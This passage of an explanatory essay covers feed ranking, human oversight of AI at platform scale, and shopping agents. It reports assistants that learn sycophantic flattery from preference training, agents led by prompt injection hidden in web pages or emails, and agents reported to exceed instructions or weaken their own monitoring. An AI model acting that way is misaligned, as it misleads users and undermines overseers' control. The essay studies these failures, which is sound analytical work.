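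Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest why. They asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated positively with their own (0.30 on average). But when the algorithm chose among those posts, the values it promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted values very slightly matched Republicans' own.

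People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but this was much less true of their replies, probably because people often reply to argue. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. So if our user replies angrily to post A, the network may learn to show her more posts that make her angry, and she may reply to those too.

Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this loop causes the mismatch. Their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and replies made up less than 7% of it. X considers reply-seeking enough of a problem to label posts that push people to reply. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that, by X's description, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's score, but outsiders can't confirm that this is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

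There is less evidence about other platforms. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with fake accounts and found that TikTok's feed treated accounts trained on Democratic videos differently from those trained on Republican videos. Such tests can detect a political skew, but fake accounts have no values to compare with the feed.

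### What happens when researchers change the feed

Researchers have run several experiments to test whether a feed that clashes with people's values harms them, and whether one that matches their values benefits them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they opened them, without X's help. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, including support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added extra flagged posts for others.

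People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with an unchanged feed, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

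The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to about 4 degrees, and nobody knows whether it lasted. Making feeds less hostile may also cost a platform money. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in engagement, but according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version later published in *Science* found that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts.

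Turning the algorithm off is a simpler idea. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues and were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But people who switched the algorithm off did not become less conservative, and neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties.

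The reason may be that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in the chronological feed. If this is right, the DSA's option of a feed without profiling helps less than it seems, because someone who chooses it after five years on a platform still follows accounts the algorithm recommended.

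An important weakness of the study is that only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed. They had actively chosen it, so they may react to an algorithm differently from other users. The study also covers only one summer on X, which has changed its ranker a great deal since then.

Piccardi and colleagues removed most hostile posts from view and changed people's feelings about the other party in a week. Gauthier and colleagues studied a chronological feed, which still contains every hostile post from the accounts a person follows, and found no such change in seven weeks. This suggests that what a ranker selects for matters more than whether there is one.

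### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of this idea is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve society, picked three winners and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied the algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, including a control group, for up to six months around the 2024 US election:

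- One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- One added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

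Together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term increase of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of that increase. Only the algorithm that moved outrage down and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on their own.

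The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Values conflict here because the news algorithm reduced hostility the most but also made people enjoy their feeds less. A platform might keep that algorithm for the sake of the country's politics, but would drop it if it served only its users' enjoyment.

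The effect on business was smaller than many people would expect. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So at least on X, the existing feed wasn't the best one for keeping people there, and the company could perhaps have made it slightly less hostile without losing business.

These numbers probably understate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, and it couldn't change what other users posted. If our network rewarded careful arguments for everyone, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them. But they might also learn to fake the qualities the algorithm rewards, for example by opening every attack with a compassionate sentence.

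An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, had more encouraging results for users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes how researchers gave 2,000 people one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed maximised engagement, one limited the influence of the few people who post the most extreme material, and one was chronological. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), people with the second feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed, and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. But Bluesky's users lean to the left, so they may have less to argue about than people on Facebook.

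### Why assistants learn to flatter people

Developers of assistants face a similar problem, because they also train on a substitute for what people value. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give higher scores to the kind they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well.

Training an assistant on people's preferences can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. The usual model of such comparisons scores the flattering answer higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the assistant's odds of flattering someone by e<sup>0.41/β</sup>, where β sets how strongly the developer keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to flatter people half the time and β is 0.1,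 the odds rise from 1:1 to about 58:1, so it flatters them 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical result, but it pushes in that direction.

The best-known example is a flattering GPT-4o update to ChatGPT, which praised poor ideas and endorsed users' anger until OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery under control. A few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

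A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so this failure suggests that companies can't fix a feed or an assistant just by asking people what they like.

Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond one faulty update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. The paper also reports experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the AI more.

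The person who loses out here may never have used the assistant. If our network's assistant tells a man he was right to shout at his sister, he gives the answer a thumbs-up, which the network records as a satisfied user, and he doesn't apologize to her.

Making an assistant friendlier can do similar harm. Lujain Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to sound warmer. The retrained models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on several kinds of task, and they were especially likely to agree with a false belief when the user sounded sad. Our network's product managers might ask for a warmer tone without realising that it could also make the assistant's medical advice worse.

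Still, developers can measure flattery fairly easily. They can ask a model to judge the same essay twice, once when the user claims to have written it and once when the user claims to dislike it, and check whether the verdict changes. They can also have trained raters with no stake in the argument judge whether the assistant should have disagreed. If they include these results in the training signal, they are doing what our network did when it added the survey weight, and must again decide how much honesty should count against popularity.

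### Asking users for their considered opinion

China's government chooses which values count. People elsewhere have proposed several other sources of values, but each has a serious problem.

The simplest option is for a feed to serve users' stated preferences. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets they had collected by each user's preferences, the new feed had less anger and hostility than Twitter's.

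But the reduction came almost entirely from removing hostility towards the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and readers saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with. So a feed that gave people what they asked for might be more pleasant but also more one-sided. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with millions of posts could perhaps find polite opponents people would be happy to read. They also found that choosing the less hostile tweet when two were equally popular removed much of the problem, though this adds a value that users hadn't asked for.

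It could also help to ask users about an answer some time after they receive it. A person who has just read a flattering answer about a quarrel with his sister is a poor judge of it, but he might judge it better after a month, when he knows whether she is speaking to him. Companies rarely collect such feedback because it arrives slowly and few people reply.

### Looking for agreement between divided groups

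Another approach is to promote what people who usually disagree both approve of. X already does this with Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate. Its software treats each rating roughly as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only left-leaning raters like a note, the viewpoint term explains their ratings, and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. The helpfulness term rises when raters on both sides like the note, because their viewpoints can't explain that agreement. X generally shows a note once its helpfulness term reaches about 0.40.

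This makes it hard for one side to win by numbers alone, a large advantage over counting likes. However, most proposed notes never reach the threshold, including accurate ones on subjects where the two sides can't agree on anything. The method also favours already respectable opinions. In 1996, when Gallup found that only 27% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, a feed built this way would probably have hidden most arguments for it.

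The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also gives reason for modest expectations. The algorithm that showed posts both parties were likely to value had no statistically significant effect on hostility by itself, and people whose feeds used it spent less time on X.

### Public deliberation and human rights

A company could instead ask a representative group of citizens to discuss the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI assistant. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social categories and did about as well at language and maths. This is good evidence that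 developers can build publicly chosen values into an assistant.

Somebody still has to choose which public to consult and what to ask. A thousand Americans can't speak for our network's users in a hundred countries, and the company can ignore any answer that would cost it money. Citizens are also much better able to agree that an assistant should be honest than to decide whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 13. To decide that, they would need to see the feeds that each weight produces, which only the company can show them.

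Using human rights avoids some of this, because most governments have already accepted them. Engineers could treat them as limits instead of weights. Our network could rule out showing a job advertisement mostly to men, no matter how many clicks that would bring, and maximise its score among the remaining options.

But human rights give little guidance on how to rank the posts that remain once a feed has met those limits. Neither a friend's wedding photo nor a recipe violates anyone's rights, and the network still has to put one of them first. Rights can also conflict, as with the unproven accusation against a politician, and the engineer would then still have to choose a weight.

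### Letting people choose their ranker

People may not need to agree on one set of values, because a platform could host the posts and let other organisations rank them. One user could then pick a feed from her newspaper and another could pick one from his church. Bluesky works partly like this, and the Piccardi experiment showed that an outside group can reorder X's feed with a delay of about three seconds when someone first opens it.

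Letting people choose among different rankers on the same platform would take much of the power over public debate away from a few companies, and people could switch rankers without losing their connections to friends. It would also create competition over values, which hardly exists when each platform has one feed.

Most people, though, will probably never choose a ranker. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of users were on X's default feed, although an alternative was in the next tab. Whoever sets the default would still choose the values for most users. An outside ranker would also need to see posts by a person's friends, who may not have agreed to that. Some people would choose a ranker because it is hostile. Their choice would deserve some respect, but it would not protect the people they went on to harass.

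The most defensible arrangement probably uses human rights to set the limits, gives substantial weight to people's considered preferences by default, and lets anyone switch to another ranker. Agreement between groups seems most useful for judging disputed facts, where a majority on one side shouldn't be enough to settle them. This judgement rests on fairness as much as evidence, and nobody has tested such a combination on a large platform for more than a few months.

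### Long-term tests

Better experiments could settle much of the argument, but most would need the platforms' help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely give it.

One reason is sample size. A common rule of thumb is that each group in an experiment needs about 16 people divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. The combined effect on hostility in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was 0.027, which requires about 22,000 people per group. To detect a difference of 0.01 between two rankers, researchers would need 160,000 per group. That many people are very hard to recruit from outside, but they would be less than 0.1% of our network's users. The network could also include people on phones and new users who haven't yet followed anyone. Including new users would show whether a ranker matters most at the start, as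 the results from X suggest.

The network should assign whole communities to a ranker, such as everyone in a town or a language group, and keep that ranker in place for two years. If the network changes the feed only for scattered individuals, their friends keep posting for the old algorithm, and nobody learns whether writers would adapt to the new one. A fair comparison would need many communities, since any two towns can differ in many ways. The researchers should be independent and announce in advance what they will measure, including whether people are glad after a year that they had this feed, how they treat their opponents, and whether harassment of people outside the platform falls.

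If an engagement-based feed did as well as the others on all of these, critics would lose much of their case against it. But companies could no longer claim that they were only giving people what they want if a feed that gave survey answers a large weight left people better informed and happier, with only a small drop in the time they spent on it.

For assistants, the network could compare a version trained on immediate ratings with one trained partly on what users think of its advice three months later. Researchers would ask users about their decisions and relationships and, with permission, put the same questions to a friend or relative. They would have to stop the trial early if one version was clearly harming people, and they shouldn't include children or anyone in crisis. The answers from friends and relatives would matter most, because they could reveal harm from advice that users had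 rated as good.

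## Whether people can stay in control at platform scale

Even a well-chosen goal does little good if nobody notices when a feed or assistant stops pursuing it. In the most familiar kind of human control, a person checks each decision before it takes effect. A doctor might do this with an AI's opinion on 30 scans a day, but a platform's AI makes far too many decisions for a person to check each one.

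### Why people can't check every conversation

Suppose an assistant much busier than our network's holds 1 billion conversations a day, and 0.01% of them are seriously harmful. The company builds a detector that catches 90% of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Conversations a day |
|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 90,000 |
| Harmful but missed | 10,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,999,000 |
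| All flagged conversations | 10,089,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If one reviewer can read 200 conversations a day, the company would need about 50,000 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

The reviewers' workload comes mainly from false alarms, because harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones. Making the detector catch every harmful conversation would hardly change the workload. If engineers cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, reviewers would get about 190,000 flags a day, nearly half of them correct, and 950 people could read them all. But they would usually read them after the user had received the answer.

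People therefore have to control the system as a whole. They can choose its goal, set limits on what it may do, check samples of its behaviour and stop it if the samples look bad. For example, before a launch, managers could decide to withdraw the new version if the rate of serious harm doubles. If 500 reviewers read a random 100,000 conversations a day, they should find about 10 harmful ones at the usual rate. Chance alone would produce 20 or more on only about one day in 300, so the company would probably notice a doubling within a few days.

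Sampling protects later users but not the people in the sampled conversations. It also works badly for harm that the detector misses. Those 10,000 conversations are among about 990 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of one million would contain only about 10 of them. The company would also need user complaints and tests for particular failures.

Some philosophers would still call this human control. With weapons and self-driving cars in mind, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to people in the situation, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects. A company could meet both conditions without reading most of an assistant's answers,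 but a manager who approves a launch without understanding the test results would fail the second.

### What users control

A user's main control over a feed is the option to turn off personalisation. The European Commission confirms that TikTok, Facebook and Instagram offer this option, but the DSA doesn't require companies to publish how many people use it. The best available figure comes from an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. Take-up may be much lower on platforms where the option is harder to find.

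In April 2025, EDRi (2025) complained to the Irish regulator about Meta's version. The complaint relied partly on DSA rules that require an easy way to switch feeds and an interface that doesn't manipulate people. That October, a Dutch court ruled against Meta in a similar case and ordered it to remember users' choice of feed, because its apps had been returning people to the profiled version.

Meta has also resisted making the two options equally visible, and called it an overreach when Europe's data protection authorities drafted guidelines that would require it. Meta has reason to think presentation matters, because in 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Many people refused, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Few people had looked for the equivalent setting before,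 so low use of a hard-to-find option is weak evidence that people are happy with the default.

Users can leave a personalised feed fairly reliably, but the controls for steering it often have little effect. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky used data from 22,722 YouTube users who had installed a browser extension. Compared with a control group, pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. The Commission's complaint that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working suggests that this problem isn't limited to YouTube.

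### How much moderation is automatic

Staff have much more control over the system than users do, but software already makes a large share of their decisions. The DSA requires platforms to record each decision to remove or restrict content in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms in the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Of these, 43%, or about 9 million a day, were fully automated. If each reviewer properly examined 200 decisions a day, the platforms would have needed 60,000 reviewers to handle the other 12 million for the EU alone.

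The real share of automated decisions could be much higher. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million entries from eight social platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok recorded most of its decisions as fully automated, while X recorded almost none, even though it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram recorded none, although their own transparency reports described extensive automation. These differences probably reflect how companies fill in the form more than how much work people do.

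The same companies must report how well their software performs. Precision is the share of the software's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all violations that it catches. In the invented example above, precision is 0.9% and recall is 90%. Trujillo and colleagues list what some platforms reported:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
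| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, users' content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures show why accuracy is nearly useless for rare harms. Its software can miss almost half of all violations and still be right about almost every post, because most posts break no rule. In our example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. YouTube's recall figure implies that its software catches about one violation in 670, which is hard to believe, so YouTube may have used a different definition. To measure recall properly, a company has to estimate how many violations it missed, and regulators can't compare these figures until they know how each company made that estimate.

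### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A person who checks an automated decision may simply accept it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

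Content reviewers could plausibly do worse, since 200 conversations in an eight-hour day leaves under two and a half minutes for each. They might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss harmful conversations, because people get used to dismissing flags when 99% are false alarms. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If our 50,000 reviewers missed harmful conversations at that rate, another 27,000 would get through every day.

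Meta objected that the data protection guidelines would require people to review automated safety functions "at an operationally impossible scale". The number of first decisions supports this claim. The DSA is more practical because it requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, which lets people concentrate on disputed cases.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People usually appeal when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that half of all decisions are wrong. Independent review also fails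 when reviewers can't see the evidence. The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that platforms don't supply the content needed for a review in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts.

People can also appeal a decision only if they know it went against them. Users get an explanation when a platform removes their post, but not when an assistant gives them bad medical advice.

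Scale is a much weaker excuse for automating decisions about the product itself. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new features. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

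A company makes far fewer product changes than moderation decisions, and one product change can affect a billion people. If people can't check individual answers, they need to carefully examine the goals and limits that shape those answers. Using software to approve the goals and limits too would remove human judgement from the stage where it can do the most good. Automating the review of a minor change, such as a new button colour, still seems sensible.

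### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes human oversight in unusual detail. Providers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
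- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. So a company couldn't comply by appointing a junior employee who is able to stop the system but isn't allowed to. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. The article doesn't require someone to approve every output, so checking a sample of outputs and having a reliable way to halt the system could be enough in some cases.

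But these rules don't apply until December 2027, and most feeds and assistants will fall outside them even then. The Act classifies AI as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or influencing votes. An assistant sold for general questions has no such purpose. A feed designed to entertain people probably isn't "intended" to influence an election either, even if it changes how they vote.

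Simply extending Article 14 to feeds would not be enough, because a person in charge of a feed can't interpret each ranking. Regulators would also have to specify how large a sample of rankings to review, which results should trigger a halt, and who may order one.

### Whether regulators can halt a feature

Regulators have sometimes stopped AI products within days. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age question at sign-up and a form for people who didn't want OpenAI to train on their data. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend that use.

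Both cases relied on data protection law. Under the DSA, TikTok suspended its rewards scheme two days after a warning from the Commission, but a similar warning over Grok has not led to an order. Even in two days, the busy assistant in our example would hold 2 billion conversations, about 200,000 of them seriously harmful.

A regulator also depends on the company's engineers to carry out an order. OpenAI can stop its research models within 35 seconds, but few companies have shown that they can remove one public feature quickly without breaking others. Removing a feature gets harder as AI becomes part of the core service. If AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary Search become one product, as Haynes expects, stopping the AI answers might require Google to rebuild its search engine or switch off a service that hundreds of millions of Europeans use daily. Regulators would understandably hesitate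 to order either.

### Agents that act through people's accounts

An AI agent gives its user more chances to intervene than a feed does, because it can ask before it acts. OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "always-on agents". Each has its own computer and keeps working between conversations. Users can write rules for their dot, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts.

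Suppose someone asks a dot to buy the winter coat from the first section. Under the recommended setting, the dot asks her before it opens each new website. It may then ask to sign in with a saved password. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), she approves a login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or she clears the site's data. She can follow each step in an activity log, and she can pause or delete the dot. OpenAI requires her to take the most sensitive actions herself, such as changing a password or transferring money.

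When the dot finds a coat, it can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which so far only American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan can use. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user sees the item, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one, and OpenAI records what the user allowed. Meta's Muse also asks for approval first, and it can make payments through other apps too, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026).

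These are good controls over the payment, but they give the user little say in which coat the agent chooses. The approval screen shows the coat the agent picked, not the cheaper ones it rejected. If a sales fee or a false review influenced the search, the user would approve the result without knowing.

People may also stop reading approval screens if they see too many. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser security warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users ignored about a quarter of the warnings about dangerous websites but 70% of those about insecure connections. Warnings can work, but their design matters a great deal. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, its user will probably get into the habit of saying yes.

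According to Constantin, OpenAI expects people to eventually let AI agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods. A user would then control her agent much as a company controls its assistant, by setting a goal and limits and checking the results afterwards. A limit of $100 a week would prevent a disastrous loss, but the agent could still waste $90 every week.

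The agent may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it". If 10 million agents each visited 50 pages a day and one visit in a million led to a successful attack, 500 attacks would succeed daily. Companies have also reported agents that exceeded their instructions or weakened their own monitoring, so logs and stop controls have to work without the agent's cooperation.

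### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Some mistakes are easy to reverse. Shoppers in the EU can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. But this right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for a fixed date, and a person can't take back an angry email sent to an employer.

Liability is less clear. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, so a buyer whose coat arrives torn can dispute the charge as usual. But if the agent misunderstood her and bought an undamaged coat in the wrong size, the shop did nothing wrong, and OpenAI's record shows that she approved the purchase.

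She could be worse off once agents buy without approval. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a bank could argue that she authorised the agent. Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. The law was useful when the software was a simple ordering system. An agent's developer is better placed than the user to prevent the agent from misreading a request, and would have a reason to do so if the developer had to share the loss.

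### When an agent enters another company's platform

Besides an agent's user and developer, the companies whose websites it visits may want control over it, including the ability to keep it out. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon, Schwab and JPMorgan also block them, according to Constantin.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, even if they had given permission. An appeals court threw out that order on 4 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling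 in place in September.

The appeal depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the anti-hacking laws Amazon relied on punish unauthorised access. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore decided that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

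This reasoning may not protect an agent that has more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have a weaker defence than Perplexity, though a shopper would hardly notice the difference. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Amazon can still sue over its terms of service.

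If Amazon can exclude every outside AI agent, customers may have to use Amazon's own, and Amazon has less reason than an outside developer to tell them that another shop is cheaper. But a website has to recognise agents to block one that is behaving dangerously or making thousands of false bookings. A fair rule would probably require agents to identify themselves and let websites exclude them for security reasons, but not just because they help customers shop elsewhere. Under this rule, a bank would have a much stronger case for excluding agents than a shop would.

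### Tests of whether control is real

Companies can describe buttons, logs and review teams without showing that any of them work. Better evidence would come from tests in which control could visibly fail:

| Who has the control | What to measure | A sign of weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Feed users | How many choose a feed without profiling when both options are equally visible and the choice lasts | Take-up jumps when the option becomes easier to find |
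| Agent users | How many reject a deliberately wrong purchase during a test | Most approve it |
| Reviewers | How often they correct wrong verdicts that testers have added to their work | They accept nearly all of them |
| Company managers | The rate of harm in random samples, including unflagged conversations | They know only how much the company removed |
| Regulators | The time between an order and the removal of a feature for every user | Engineers need weeks, or can't remove it separately |

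Outsiders also need records they can trust. The European Commission has given platforms' transparency reports and the public database the same categories so that researchers can compare them. The first comparison showed large gaps. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported about 30 million decisions to act on users' content on its own initiative, but the database contained only 170,000. X typically took about a month to submit its decisions, which is too slow for outsiders to notice a fault while it is happening.

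The halt test would be the easiest to start. A regulator could ask a platform to switch off its assistant for an hour in one small country and time how long the shutdown takes. The interruption would do the company little harm, and its engineers would find out which other features stop working before they had to shut the assistant down in an emergency.
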